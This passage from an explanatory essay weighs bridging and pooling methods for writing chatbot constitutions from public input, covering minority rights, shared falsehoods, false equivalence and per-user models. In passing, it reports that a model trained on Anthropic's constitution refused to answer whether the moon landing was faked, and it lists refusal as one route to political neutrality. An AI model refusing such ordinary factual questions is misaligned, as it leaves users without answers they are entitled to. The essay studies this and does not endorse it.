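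The choice of participants can exclude people before any groups are formed. Huang and colleagues left out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Such people may have distinctive views about what a chatbot should do. Stray would include only "significant" positions, roughly those that many people hold or that affect many people, but someone would have to set the threshold.

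Counting small groups separately still doesn't secure their rights. Suppose 95% of one large group and 60% of another support a principle that protects a religious minority. Its product score (0.95 × 0.60) is 0.57, so it would have missed the cut-off for the public constitution, even though a basic right should not depend on both groups' approval.

The usual remedy is to fix some protections in advance and use public input for the rest. Anthropic's own constitution draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Konya and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare their finished policies with the same declaration, and it found no conflicts. But it classed 73–87% of the comparisons as unrelated, so the result is little evidence of how the process would treat a right that most people opposed. The lower bias of the model with the public constitution is more encouraging, though a test of stereotypes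 covers only a small part of what rights protect.

### Agreement on falsehoods

If most people in both groups believe a myth, bridging and pooling will both reward an answer that repeats it. The two methods differ when only one group is mistaken. If the car-ban question were factual and Answer 1 were correct, pooling would choose it, while both bridging rules would choose an answer that the smaller group accepted instead. If Answer 1 were false, bridging would protect users from the larger group's mistake.

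Stray argues that maximum equal approval will often favour accuracy, because a side that cares about evidence won't approve of an answer that leaves out important facts. The 2026 survey didn't test this hypothesis. It deliberately asked about values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, rather than facts, such as whether climate change is happening. Community Notes gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis, since many accurate notes on divisive subjects probably go unpublished.

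*AI's Political Architecture* raises the related danger of false equivalence, in which neutrality gives fringe views equal time. Stray uses the shape of the earth as an example and concedes that a chatbot would be tiresome if it hedged on such a well-supported fact. A developer therefore needs to separate factual questions from disputes about values before applying the rule, and people may also disagree about which questions are factual.

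Applying bridging to principles instead of individual answers could avoid part of the problem. The public constitution favoured objectivity and evidence. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model trained on it explained why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real, whereas the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. People only had to agree on how the model should treat facts, not on whether the landing happened. This is one example, and a group that distrusts scientists might support "objectivity" and still reject the answer.

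### Several views or a model for each user

A chatbot can present several views without anyone measuring approval. The balanced answers in the survey did this, and their success suggests that a simple instruction may achieve much of what a bridging reward would. Stray and colleagues contrast their measure with OvertonScore, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed in a study with 1,208 participants. OvertonScore counts how many of the perspectives within the range of accepted debate appear in an answer, so adding another one always improves the score. Approval, however, can fall as an answer gets longer or gives space to a view that some readers dislike, so measuring it is useful for deciding how many views to include and how to word them.

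*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) lists presenting several reasonable views among the ways to approximate neutrality, along with refusing or avoiding a question. The models it tested, which are now old, presented several views in fewer than one in seven answers to questions about voting. Most of the rest were direct answers that the researchers did not consider biased, so a chatbot doesn't need to list several views every time politics comes up.

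Another alternative is to adapt the model to each user. The larger group could get Answer 1, and the smaller group could get an answer that supports its view. If 95% of each group approved of its own answer, overall approval would be 95%, well above any figure in the table. No shared answer can get higher overall approval than answers perfectly tailored to each user.

The survey suggests that the gain from siding with the user would be modest in practice, because approval was less than 10% lower for balanced answers than for answers on the user's own side. Stray and colleagues also argue that one source trusted by opposing sides is better for society than several that each serve one side. They base this on political theory and earlier work on fragmentation, since their survey didn't measure the effects of using either kind of chatbot.

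Personal models also need reward models that can follow different people's preferences. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this ability with 1,097 examples from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Its answers vary along five linguistic dimensions, so it mostly covers how a model says something. A developer could adapt length or tone to each user, which rarely affects anyone else, and still use cross-group approval to decide how the model handles a political dispute.
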